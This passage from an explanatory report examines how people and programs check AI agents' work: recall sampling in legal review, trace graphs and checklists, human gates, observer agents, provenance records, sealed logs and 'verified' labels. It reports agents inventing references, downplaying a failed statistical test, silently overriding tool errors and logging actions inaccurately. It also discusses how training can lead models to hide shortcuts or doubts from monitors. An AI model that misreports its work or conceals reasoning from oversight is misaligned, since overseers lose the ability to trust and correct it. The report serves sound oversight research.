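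People who check a discard pile may also want to find little in it, because every relevant document they find lowers the recall they can report. In the Irish lawsuit, Harbison and colleagues compared samples of the discard pile with a more thorough method that sampled several parts of the collection. When the original reviewers checked the discard pile, recall came out higher than with the thorough method for five of the six requests where both were available. The largest gap was 91% against 59%. For another request, which was vaguely worded, the checkers could justify rejecting practically everything and reported a recall of 98% to 100%. Having other reviewers check the pile did not reliably help. Mixing discarded documents with accepted ones, so that the checker doesn't know which is which, would probably be safer.

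Keeling and colleagues used a discard sample to argue that the real recall in their case was much higher than 75%. They estimated that about 252,000 of 3.4 million relevant documents remained in the discard pile, which gives a recall of 92.7%. They attributed the improvement mainly to attachments and related emails, which the company handed over even when the program had ranked them low. But the two estimates come from different samples, a practice that Harbison and colleagues warn against. The discard pile also seems to contain only documents that never reached the lawyers. Adding the roughly 118,000 that the lawyers may have wrongly rejected would lower recall to about 89%.

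A random sample can estimate how many documents are missing, but it is unlikely to find a particular one. If five crucial documents were among the 92,000, a sample of 1,500 would have an 8% chance of including any of them. To find them, the lawyers need a targeted search, for example for the names of the people involved or words that appear in the documents they already have.

### Language models as reviewers

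Language models can now do the first reading. In *Beyond the Bar* (Omrani, Yang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 judged documents from a live lawsuit, using parts of the human reviewers' written instructions. Senior lawyers on the case decided the correct answers for a sample of 547 documents.

| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| First reading by contract lawyers | 55% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 60% |
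| GPT-4 Turbo | 89% | 61% |

Relativity, which sells review software, carried out the study with a partner firm. The senior lawyers could see both the human and the GPT-4 decisions when they made their own, and an explanation from GPT-4 may have persuaded them to call a borderline document relevant. The models are also several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

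The most useful result for a reviewer may be that missed documents were far more common where GPT-4 had disagreed with the contract lawyers, as in the experiment with second opinions. Among 90 sampled documents that the lawyers had rejected but GPT-4 had selected, 38 were relevant, compared with only 3 of 90 that both had rejected.

A later case study for the law firm Redgrave compared Relativity's language-model tool with an older process in which a ranking program selected documents and people read them. It reported 87.7% recall and 28.6% precision for the language model, and 64.4% recall and 39.2% precision for the older process. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) reanalysed these results and found the comparison unfair because people had screened the older program's selection but not the language model's.

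In the reanalysis, the differences in effectiveness practically vanished when both had human screening or neither did. Much of the newer technology's apparent advantage came from letting people reject documents. According to the reanalysis, an expert's answer key can also favour reviewers who happen to share the expert's idea of relevance.

In these comparisons, the models judged documents that someone had already collected. Agents can also decide what to search for next, which adds a risk. *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (2026) describes how one wrong classification can affect an agent's next search and then hundreds of later decisions. Measuring recall and precision at the end would not show where the first error occurred. The paper proposes sending doubtful cases to a lawyer at each stage, which would help only if the agent is uncertain when it is wrong.

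### Where agent work differs

A company in a lawsuit can sample everything it left out because it has a fixed collection of documents. But the search agent for the market report drew on the whole web, and nobody could list every fact the report might have mentioned. Sampling the search results the agent rejected would estimate recall only for those results, which never included the subsidy notice.

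Legal review also leaves the documents unchanged, so anyone can take a wrongly rejected email out of the discard pile and judge it again. But putting a missing figure back into an agent's spreadsheet means redoing the later steps as well.

A recall of 80% can be acceptable in discovery, partly because the law requires a reasonable effort and many relevant documents repeat each other. But a report that mentions four of the five facts that matter for a warehouse could lead to the wrong decision. Lawyers also have an opponent who knows the dispute, wants the missing documents and can complain to a judge, while only the manager is looking for gaps in the market report.

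Agent work is easier to check than legal documents when its facts have a single correct value. People can disagree about whether an email "relates to" a company's forecasts, but the yearbook gives one average price for a cargo bike. Researchers who plant wrong prices in a pipeline know how many there are, so they can measure how many a reviewer misses without first agreeing on what counts as an error.

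## What happens when reviewers are shown the steps

The trace of the market report would show the manager the nineteen unreported forecasts. The AI auditor that Luo and colleagues tested did better when it had logs and code. But a person may skim a long trace, misread it or never open it.

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes users who compared an agent's final screen with what they expected and went through the history only if the two didn't match. This is a sensible way to find the cause of a visible error, but a reviewer who did this would never open the trace of a market report that looked fine.

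### A graph of the finished run

For *From Review to Reuse*, a paper on how people check completed runs, Wu and colleagues built a program that turns a trace into a graph. Each box is an operation, such as reading a file or classifying a review, and the lines show where its output went. The reviewer can click on a box to see its inputs, settings and outputs, and can run that step again.

Twenty people who used AI agents at least once a week judged whether an agent had completed an office task successfully. In every session they read a description of the task and the prompt, watched a replay of the run with a checklist of its main steps, and could inspect the output. In half the sessions they also had the graph. They judged correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it, a statistically significant difference.

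Each of the four tasks contained a different error.

| Task | Error | Right without the graph | Right with the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort news articles | The prompt swapped the destinations of relevant and irrelevant articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| List books | The prompt left out a separate sheet for non-fiction | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Add new customer reviews to a spreadsheet | The agent read the existing reviews but didn't use them to filter out old ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
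| Screen job applicants | The agent accepted a fictional place as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The graph helped most when the error changed where information went. In the news task, lines led to the wrong boxes. In the book task, a branch was missing, and one participant said, "There should be a third branch." To notice this, the participant had to know from the task description that there should be three sheets.

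The graph also showed that the existing customer reviews went unused, because no line ran from them to the step that added new ones. Four of six participants overlooked the missing line. In the job task, a graph of a correct run would have looked much the same, so a reviewer had to question the place name itself to find the error.

These samples are very small. Even in the news task, if the graph made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between 1 out of 6 and 5 out of 6 would appear about 8% of the time.

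Another weakness is that every run contained an error, so a person who rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The graph may have made people more suspicious, and the experiment couldn't measure how often it would lead them to reject correct work. But suspicion is probably not the whole explanation, because in the tasks where the error changed the structure of the graph, 70% of the people who found the error said the graph had helped them notice it.

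### Comparing sources

Wu and colleagues also went through the screen recordings to see how people had checked each run.

| What people did | Right without the graph | Right with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| No visible checking | 0 of 3 | No sessions |
| Checked only the output | 1 of 10 | No sessions |
| Checked only the graph | Not possible | 0 of 2 |
| Checked the output and the graph, but did not compare sources | Not possible | 4 of 8 |
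| Compared sources with each other | 6 of 10 | 11 of 13 |

Comparing sources could mean checking the output against the prompt, or rerunning one step and comparing its result with the final output. People who checked only the output often just looked for the expected items. One participant accepted the job screening because the folder held three CVs and the spreadsheet had three rows, one of them marked as a fit.

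People who compared sources did fairly well even without the graph. A manager can likewise compare the original request with the market report without seeing a trace. However, participants chose how to check, and someone who has already noticed something odd has more reason to compare sources. So the table doesn't show how much a careless reviewer would gain from being told to do so.

The graph seems to have helped people judge correctly in ways beyond encouraging them to compare sources. People compared sources in 13 sessions with the graph and 10 without it, a small difference. But among those who compared, 85% judged correctly with the graph and 60% without it. Among those who didn't compare, 40% judged correctly with the graph and 8% without it.

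People also understood the runs better with the graph. They recalled 94% of the agent's main steps, up from 78%, and answered 82% of questions about the process correctly, up from 57%. But they misjudged 8 of the 23 runs, so reviewers can know what an agent did and still be unable to tell whether it was the right thing to do.

### The price of an aquarium pass

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its display lists the plan, each action and summaries of groups of actions, with screenshots alongside.

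In the first study, participants supervised the agent on several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family with children aged 2 and 5 would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets. Ten of twelve attempts produced a wrong answer.

In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to look at the right moment.

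Some of the difficulty came from ambiguity in the question. Ticket prices varied from day to day, and the three participants who saw this wanted to use different prices: the average, the highest or the weekend price. If an agent picks one of these without asking, its calculation may be correct but use a price that doesn't fit the family's plans.

Participants found the display long and repetitive, and some decided not to check even when they had doubts. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and trusted it anyway. Another, who was ordering a pizza and side dishes, read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart. The cart contained only two, so reading the inaccurate log could not reveal the error.

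### Three ways to shorten a trace

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries of a finished run. One was a flowchart of the main actions. Another was a short text that justified the answer and linked to screenshots. The third was a checklist of what a correct answer required, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. The full trace was available next to each summary.

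Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged three runs with each summary. Two of the three runs had a wrong output.

| Summary | Wrong outputs judged rightly | Correct outputs judged rightly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages for wrong outputs represent 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements, so differences that look large amount to only three to six judgements. Each summary also came with its own tasks, and the checklist's may have been easier. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted the answer that there was too little information to decide.

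People spent longer with the checklist and consulted the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the text. Some found the checklist confusing because it had little connection to the order of events. It may have worked better partly because it was harder to follow, which sent people back to the trace.

In the third study, the researchers therefore built the checklist into the trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on it brought up the relevant passage and highlighted part of a screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the outputs were wrong.

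People correctly judged 37 of 48 runs (77%) with the new display and 35 of 48 (73%) with the ordinary trace. The averages in the paper imply that even this small difference did not come from finding more errors.

| | Ordinary trace | Trace with linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
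| Average confidence when people missed an error | 3.6 out of 7 | 4.8 out of 7 |

The time saved is uncertain because the confidence interval includes the possibility of no difference. The interval for the rise in reviewers' confidence only just excludes zero. A real rise would matter because a reviewer who misses an error but feels unsure may still ask a colleague or look again.

The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. They had written the checklists and highlights by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a tick. A program that wrote the checklists would probably add its own mistakes.

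### Why the graph helped more than the checklist

People in the experiment by Wu and colleagues caught about twice as many errors when they had the graph. The linked checklist made no difference to the number of errors people caught. One reason for the different results is that people without the graph saw the prompt, a list of main steps and the output, but not the details of each step, whereas people without the checklist saw the entire trace, including every screenshot. Access to the details of each step may therefore help much more than tidying up steps that people can already see.

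The errors also differed between the office tasks and the web tasks. In three of the four office tasks, information went to the wrong place or nowhere. A web agent that looks up prices usually takes the right kind of steps, such as searching, opening a page and reading a number. The mistake is often in which page it opened or what it assumed about the family. This may be why a drawing of the steps worked well for the office tasks, while the flowchart had the worst results for web tasks.

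Participants in the third web study could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. A reviewer who looks up the prices from scratch depends much less on how the trace is laid out. Some participants said they would not do this in everyday life, so a better layout might have a larger effect, good or bad, outside the laboratory.

Chance may also explain some of the gap. If we treat every judgement as independent, the graph's benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 62 percentage points, and the checklist's effect on catching errors could be anywhere from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 28. Both displays could therefore have the same true benefit, for example 20 points.

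### When the process looks reasonable

In the study of the three summaries, people who accepted a wrong output often explained that the agent's process made sense. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." Others pointed to the evidence shown, as if its presence were enough to prove the output right. But sensible steps are weak evidence of a right answer when the agent would have taken the same steps to reach a wrong one. For example, an agent that reads the wrong row of a yearbook table still opens the yearbook, finds the table and copies a price.

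*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), a larger experiment, shows that a plan can easily reassure people. Its 248 participants used an assistant that wrote a plan for an everyday task and then carried it out. Three of the six plans were good and three had flaws. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome.

About half of the participants had to use the plans as written. They could hardly tell good plans from flawed ones. Depending on the task and group, 81% to 97% of them trusted a good plan, and 79% to 97% trusted a flawed one.

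The researchers graded the plans strictly, so trusting a flawed plan was not always a mistake. The flawed plan for paying a credit card bill still led to the right result about three times in four. But the plan for two currency exchanges combined both in a single step, and the agent then always left one out. At least 80% of the people who could not edit that plan had trusted it.

A good plan can also lead reviewers to miss a fault in its execution. The plan for a holiday in Japan was correct, and 81% of the people who could not edit it trusted it. The assistant then usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When nobody approved its individual actions, it got the right result in at most about 6% of cases.

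Explanations can also make people give less weight to what they already know. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had relevant information that they knew the AI lacked. Their final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, and 81.3% to 81.7% of the time when they saw it. A brief explanation had about the same effect as a long one. A manager who has heard a rumour that a subsidy is ending may doubt it after reading a convincing account of the agent's search.

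The tone of an explanation can also affect whether people report errors. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, asked 800 people to read an AI's reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. Words such as "definitely" and "obvious" lowered the odds that people reported an error by about 39% compared with a neutral tone. These words had no clear effect on how much people agreed with the AI or trusted it.

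### What the agent never looked for

A trace records what an agent did, so it contains little about steps the agent should have taken but didn't. A participant in the third web study wanted to know whether the agent had searched thoroughly, but said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

Screenshots sometimes hint at a step the agent skipped. In the first web study, the agent had to find all the appetisers with tuna on a recipe site, and five of ten attempts were wrong. In most of those, the agent had not scrolled down to the examples in the appetiser section, although the section's heading was visible. A reviewer could have noticed the heading in a screenshot and wondered what was below it, but the list of actions would not have drawn attention to the missing scroll.

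Park and colleagues measured how much harder it is to notice something missing. Each person read one explanation, either sound or with a planted flaw, and said whether it had a factual or logical error.

| Explanation | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| An important step left out | 39.4% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |

Leaving out a step raised the share of people who reported an error by 24 percentage points, while introducing a contradiction raised it by more than 53. The wording of the question may explain part of this gap, since a reader could notice a missing step without considering it a factual or logical error. Still, missing steps were the most common flaw in the unaltered explanations from six AI models.

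A display can make some gaps easier to see. Participants in the web studies liked the lists of assumptions, which reminded them that the agent could have chosen differently. One participant preferred the checklist because it showed what the agent could not find, whereas the flowchart and the text gave an impression of confidence. A line such as "youth price not found, estimated" would have helped with the aquarium task.

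But a checklist covers only what its author thought of, just like the manager's own list of reasons against the warehouse.

### How much detail to show

Reviewers can in principle spot errors of detail in a full list of the agent's actions, but people get lost in the list. A summary is easier to follow but may leave out the detail that was wrong. In the study of the three summaries, eight participants ranked the displays by how well they supported checking, and the full trace came first on average. It was still the least popular display overall among all twelve participants.

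Summaries seem most useful to people who already know that something went wrong. In *DiLLS* (Sheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), twelve developers looked for the causes of wrong answers from a multi-agent system. They had 20 minutes for each of two runs, one with the raw log and one with summaries of the plans, the actions in each plan, and the details of each action. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with the summaries and 2.25 with the log.

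The summaries helped most with poor plans and skipped actions, which are hard to spot in a log because the reader has to compare passages that are far apart. One developer had never realised that agents could skip a task.

There was no list of the true failures, however, so some of the reported ones may not have been real. The developers' confidence also rose, from 3.4 to 4.5 out of 5, but the experiment can't show whether this was justified. All three people who examined a run agreed on 58% of the failures with the summaries and 20% with the log. The higher agreement suggests that they were finding real problems, but the summaries may also have steered them all to the same places.

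The summaries showed the developers where to look, but the developers never had to decide whether the answer was wrong. Someone deciding whether to accept an answer may read the same summary and stop looking.

The layout of the steps can affect how well people check them, even when everything they need is on the screen. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 students checked solutions to school arithmetic problems. Students who read the steps as ordinary text judged 73.5% of solutions correctly, compared with 85.6% for those who could click through a graph of the steps.

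Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so rejecting all of them would have scored 90%, more than either group scored. How often students could point out the faulty step is better evidence. They found it 66% of the time with ordinary text and 85% with the graph.

The graph may not have caused the improvement, since this display also had coloured numbers and a summary of the problem. Students who had those two features but read the steps as ordinary sentences, one at a time, found the faulty step 79% of the time. These solutions had only four to seven steps, and students could check each step without outside information, which isn't possible for most claims in a market report.

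Even a clear list of steps may leave out the reasons for them. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), participants liked seeing an agent's work one step at a time, but one complained that the agent didn't explain why it had chosen one option over others. The display also highlighted changed cells, but participants found this insufficient because it didn't show the logic behind the changes.

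For the market report, a graph with one box for each of the four agents would be easy to read but almost useless, because the boxes would be in the right order and a manager could reasonably conclude that the process was sound. If each forecast had its own box, the manager could see twenty forecasts, with a line to the report from only one. Some people would still miss this, as most did with the unused customer reviews, so the display should state in words that the agent made twenty forecasts and reported one.

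A picture of the yearbook row next to the wrong price would let the manager see the mistake in seconds, whereas a box labelled "copy price from yearbook" would look the same whichever row the agent had read. If the graph traced each reference separately, it would show no source file leading to the invented survey. The graph would not show the subsidy notice at any level of detail.

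## Checking between steps and keeping a usable record

A checkpoint right after the extraction step would have let the manager correct the wrong price in the market report before two other agents used it. Automatic checks between steps in Singh and Pawar's pipeline removed most planted numbers. A company that doesn't want to interrupt the work can instead keep a record that lets a reviewer trace the price to its source later.

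### An economics pipeline with three human gates

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested human checkpoints, which they call gates, in a pipeline of AI agents that does economic research. The agents examine a dataset, propose a question, choose a method, estimate an effect, and write and review a paper. In the controlled version, a person had to approve first the question, then the method, and finally publication. Fixed programs prepared the data and ran the statistics. The uncontrolled version used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the same prompts for the agents that both versions shared, but it had no gates, and the model wrote its own code for the data and statistics.

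Each version ran 100 times, 25 on each of four datasets. Three experts judged whether the data could answer the question, whether the method could support a causal claim, and whether the text matched the results. They did not know which version they were judging, except that a run ending with a person's refusal would have revealed it. In the uncontrolled version, 72% of runs were critical failures, compared with 16% in the controlled one.

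| Most serious fault | Uncontrolled, out of 100 runs | Controlled, out of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Invented references or facts | 21 | 3 |
| Text that did not match the results | 18 | 3 |
| A question the data could not answer | 17 | 4 |
| A method that could not support the claim | 15 | 5 |
| Faulty data processing or code | 1 | 1 |

The gap was widest for population registers from Qing-dynasty China, where the failure rate was 88% without controls and 16% with them, though each rate comes from only 25 runs. Zhu and colleagues suggest that controls help most with data the model has rarely seen in training. As a rough measure of familiarity, they searched a database of medical papers for each dataset's name and found two mentions of the registers and 18,601 of the best-known dataset.

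### Refusals that counted as successes

Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if the person at the last gate refused to publish a flawed study, because the refusal contained the failure. In the uncontrolled version, nobody could block publication, so every flawed study counted as a failure.

The experts' separate judgements give an idea of how much this matters.

| | Uncontrolled | Controlled |
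|---|---|---|
| Data could not answer the question | 63% | 17% |
| Method was not credible | 69% | 35% |
| Text was not consistent with the results | 71% | 22% |
| Counted as a failure | 72% | 16% |

In the controlled version, experts did not find the method credible in 35% of runs, yet only 16% counted as failures. So a person must have stopped a flawed study in at least 19 of the 100 runs. The share of runs in which the agents produced a flawed study, whether or not anyone stopped it, fell from 72% to 35% or more. That is still a big improvement, but much smaller than the headline one.

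A person who read only the finished studies could also have refused some of them. To match the drop from 72% to 16%, this reader would have had to refuse 56 of the 72 flawed studies, or 78%. Reviewers caught a smaller share in most of the experiments on AI work, but some of these faults, such as invented references, are fairly easy to look up. The study compares a version with three human gates and fixed code to an uncontrolled version with no human review, so it doesn't show whether checking between steps is better than final review.

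In one controlled run, the agents studied whether a Chinese health insurance scheme had reduced inflammation. They compared rural people, who could join the scheme, with urban people, who could not. This comparison is valid only if inflammation in the two groups had been moving in parallel before the scheme began. A fixed program tested this and found that it had not. In early drafts, the agents played down the problem and tried to fix it by using less of the data. In later drafts, they treated it as serious, and the human reviewer at the final checkpoint declined to publish.

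The person made this decision at the end of the run. Someone reading an ordinary final output might not have had the test result, which the fixed program calculated and stored whether or not it was favorable. The case therefore supports keeping good records as much as it supports adding checkpoints.

The earlier gates have an advantage over final review because the person approves the method before anyone has seen a result. In the cargo-bike pipeline, the manager could have settled the starting year and the price assumptions before the analysis agent made any forecast. The agent would have had no reason to try twenty versions, and the manager would have noticed if the report used different assumptions. Luo and colleagues mention two AI research systems, Carl and Zochi, that also require experts to check the work at three points, the first before any experiment starts.

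### Fixed code and human gates separately

To find out whether the gates or the fixed code made the difference, Zhu and colleagues ran the pipeline another 80 times on two of the datasets, 20 times for each combination.

| Failure rate | With human gates | Without human gates |
|---|---|---|
| With fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| With code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

Fixed code alone cut the failure rate by 35 percentage points, and gates alone cut it by 25. Fixed code also needs no reviewer time once written, so it looks like the better first step. But 20 runs is a very small sample. With fixed code in place, failures fell from seven to four when gates were added. If the gates had no effect, a difference at least that large would appear about 48% of the time.

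It is also unclear how the fixed code helped. In the main experiment, faulty data processing was the most serious fault in only one of the 72 failed runs without controls. Bad code may have led to later faults, such as a number in the paper that the code never produced, which the experts then recorded as the main fault.

### Observers in a chemistry pipeline

Other agents can also check the work between steps. *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that turns drawings of chemical reactions into database records. A planning agent decides which specialised agents should read each part of a drawing. One observer agent reviews this plan before the work starts, and another reviews each agent's output before it goes into the final records.

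Chen and colleagues tested the pipeline on 424 drawings with 3,613 reactions. A reaction counted as correct only if every structure in it was exactly right. The overall score, which combines precision and recall, was 82.2% with the observers and 77.1% without them.

They also went through one full run by hand to see what the observers had caught.

| | Plan observer | Output observer |
|---|---|---|
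| Interventions | 89 changed plans | 354 checks with a warning |
| Justified interventions | 78 | 320 |
| Justified interventions that led to a correct result | 66 | 223 |
| Drawings with an error that the observer missed | 35 (8.3%) | 51 (12.0%) |

The percentages in the last row are shares of all drawings. The observers missed a larger share of the errors. If each of the 35 drawings had one bad plan that the observer left alone, it missed 35 of 113 bad plans, or 31%. The same calculation gives 14% for the output observer, but the true share may be higher because a drawing can contain several missed errors.

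Finding an error also wasn't enough to remove it. The output observer's justified warnings went to the agent that assembles the final records, but 97 of the 320 problems (30%) remained afterwards. A checkpoint therefore needs a second check to confirm the correction.

The observer's instructions limited what it could find. A program discarded any warning about the main body of a molecule, presumably to keep the observer from spoiling correct structures. But misread structures were the most common error left in the final records, at 43%, and the observer was probably not allowed to report many of them.

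### Keeping the intermediate work

A record helps a later reviewer only if they can use it to find the material behind a statement in the final output. An ordinary trace lists events chronologically, so someone who doubts a price on page 6 may have to read hundreds of messages to find its source.

Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens*, propose that systems keep the products of each step, such as tables of evidence, lists of assumptions and decision criteria. Each product gets an address, a note of its purpose, a list of the earlier products it depends on, and a status that shows whether it is current. In their example, agents write a memo on whether to expand telehealth, and then someone requires that the plan add no cost in its first year. The system updates the criteria and redoes the plan, the recommendation and the memo, but keeps the evidence on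 how many patients use telehealth. Both authors work at a company called ThruWire, and they argue for the proposal without testing it.

The web standards body W3C has a general format for recording these links, called PROV. It describes *entities* (pieces of data), *activities* (things done to data) and *agents* (people or programs responsible for an activity). In the cargo-bike pipeline, the yearbook and the spreadsheet are entities. Copying the price is an activity that used the yearbook and generated a cell of the spreadsheet, and the extraction agent is responsible for it.

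*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends this format to cover prompts, model versions and model responses. The paper tries it on a planned system for a metal 3D printer, in which an AI agent chooses each layer's settings based partly on its earlier choices, so one bad choice can affect many later layers. An engineer can use the record to find what data led to a choice, which later results it affected, and where a wrong value entered.

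Agent records still have no common format. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that few formats cover reasoning, searches, tool calls, messages between agents and the final claims together. It recommends also recording how evidence relates to a claim, such as whether it supports or contradicts the claim. A link from the market report to the yearbook shows only that the agent used the yearbook, so someone still has to judge whether the yearbook row supports the sentence in the report.

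Research papers raise the same problem on a larger scale. Luo and colleagues want journals to require logs and code for AI-written papers and to audit what they receive. They also want the developers of research systems to make sure that the logs cover every step. Code alone would not be enough. Zhu and colleagues' pipeline supplies the scripts behind each study, so anyone with the data can repeat the estimates, but a script for the published estimate does not show how many other estimates came before it.

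### A record for one price

A minimal record for the price of €4,900 might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Who or what fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Average selling price of €4,900, page 6 | Writing agent |
| Source | Industry yearbook, page 112, saved copy | The system, from the file the agent opened |
| Exact place | Picture of the row "Sales to companies" | The system, from the position of the copied cell |
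| Operation | Copied without calculation | The system |
| Made by | Extraction agent, with model version and time | The system |
| Used in | Revenue estimate; page 6 | The system |
| Status | Current | The system |

The manager would see at once that the price applies only to bikes bought by companies, but the report needed the row for all sales. The "used in" field would also show that someone must redo the revenue estimate.

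Similar records would expose three of the other planted errors, though one would take extra work. The record for the total of 105,000 would list four figures and the operation "sum", so a program could redo the addition. The invented survey would have no saved file, so its source field would be empty. An empty field doesn't prove that a source was invented, but the manager can look up those references first.

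The growth forecast is harder to check. If the manager follows the links back from the 14% figure, they lead to one forecast and the spreadsheet it came from, and both look fine. To find the other nineteen forecasts, the manager has to follow the links forward from the spreadsheet to everything the agents made from it. Adding a field for the number of attempts to the record would make this simpler.

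This works only if the system keeps results that nobody used. Rosen and Rosen distinguish products that a system maintains for later use from working drafts, which it may or may not save. The nineteen forecasts would probably count as working drafts, so a company that wants to detect hidden selection should also keep failed and abandoned attempts.

No record of this kind would expose the missing subsidy notice, but a log of the search terms would at least show that the search agent never looked for changes in government policy.

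### Logs and the agent's own account

The system that runs the agents supplies most of the fields in the example. If the extraction agent filled in the source itself, it could name a page it had never opened, just as the writing agent cited a survey that doesn't exist. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) likewise distinguishes what an agent and its tools observably did, such as opening a file, from what the agent reports about its reasoning.

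Trying to improve an agent's behaviour can make its own account of its work less informative. Suppose a developer penalises a model during training whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts, or by taking just as many without mentioning them. A reviewer who counted mentions of shortcuts would see the same drop either way.

If a company rejects reports whenever the trace admits doubt, and later trains or selects agents based on those rejections, it might end up with agents that leave their doubts out of the trace. A log of tool calls is less prone to this problem because the agent doesn't write it, although an agent can still do harm through calls that look harmless.

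People can also alter logs. Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of eleven widely used tools for recording agent runs and found that none could prove that a stored trace was unchanged, so an administrator could edit or delete an entry undetected.

NovaFabric, the paper's system, addresses this by sealing each record. A program calculates a short code from the record's entire contents, signs it with a secret key and adds a trusted timestamp. If anyone later changes even one digit, the code no longer matches. In tests, the system detected all three kinds of tampering tried. But whoever holds the key can seal a false record, and no later check would detect it.

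A seal also can't make a record complete or correct. In the tests, the records included every expected call to a model, but only about 65% of all the evidence the test scenarios should have left. If the extraction agent copied the price from the wrong row, a sealed record preserves that mistake, which is still useful because the manager can be confident of seeing the row the agent used.

### When a label says "verified"

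Few reviewers have time to read full traces, so programs often reduce them to labels such as "correct" or "verified". A manager who sees that an agent verified a price might reasonably relax.

Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, tested how closely such labels match what happened. They gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong result about 15% of the time. A program then labelled each trace, counting a calculation as verified if the agent had run it twice.

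One of the researchers reviewed a selection of traces by hand. For the "verified" label, the program and the researcher agreed on 67 of 81 traces, or 83%. But the researcher had found real verification in only six of the 81, so a program that never gave the label would have done better, agreeing on 75.

The researcher agreed with only four of the 16 traces that the program labelled as verified. In many of the others, an agent had got stuck and repeated itself, and the program wrongly counted the repetition as careful checking. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, was 0.29, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

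The researcher could see the program's labels, which tends to raise agreement. Two other people then labelled 40 random traces without seeing any labels, and their agreement with each other was the same, a kappa of 0.29. So part of the problem is that people differ on what counts as verification. A display could avoid this by describing the action itself, for example "ran the same calculation twice" or "opened the yearbook again".

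The program also missed corrections. Agents often received a wrong result from the calculator and used the right number instead, without mentioning the error. Depending on the model, this happened in 10% to 85% of the cases where the program could determine which number the agent had used. The answer was then right, but nobody reading it would learn that the calculator was faulty.

Agents corrected wrong values far less often when they could not work out the value themselves. In a second task, they looked up the energies of molecules in a database that sometimes returned a wrong value. They used the wrong value in 681 of 702 clear cases, and repeated a faulty lookup in only 2 of 718. All the models in this task had public weights, and stronger models may be more careful. But an agent can't work out a yearbook price for itself either, so the manager should not count on the analysis agent to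 question it.

### What checks and records cost

Zhu and colleagues did not measure how long people spent at the gates. One run of their pipeline took 20 to 25 minutes and cost about a dollar in model fees. If each of the three gates took an expert ten minutes, 100 runs would need 50 hours of expert time, which would cost far more than the model. The pipeline also has to wait until the person is available, so it can't run overnight unattended.

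They propose a formula for dividing a reviewer's time between a gate at a particular step and general oversight of the whole process. The best share for the gate is

*λ* = ln(*χn* × *A* / *Z*) / *A*

Here *n* is the number of versions the agent produces at that step, *A* measures how much good the reviewer's time does at the gate, *Z* measures how much it does in general oversight, and *χ* describes how similar the versions are in quality. If *A* and *Z* are both 5 and *χ* is 2, the gate should get 28% of the reviewer's time when the agent produces two versions and 74% when it produces twenty. If the formula gives zero or a negative number, the step doesn't need a gate.

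Nobody has measured these quantities for real reviewers, and the formula assumes that extra versions cause problems unless someone checks them. Still, it fits the market report, where the step that produced twenty forecasts deserves more of the manager's half hour than the step that copied one price.

Chen and colleagues measured reviewing time. Four chemists checked the pipeline's records in a program that showed each record next to the original drawing, and also did the whole job by hand for comparison. A separate program estimated the chance that each reaction was correct, so the chemists could also check only the doubtful 35%. The costs below assume a wage of $30 an hour.

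| | Time per drawing | Cost per drawing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human check | None | $0.11 | 82% |
| Check of doubtful reactions | 4 minutes | About $2.20 | 96.6% |
| Check of all reactions | 11 minutes | About $5.50 | 99.4% |
| Work done entirely by hand | 34 minutes | About $17 | 98.4% |

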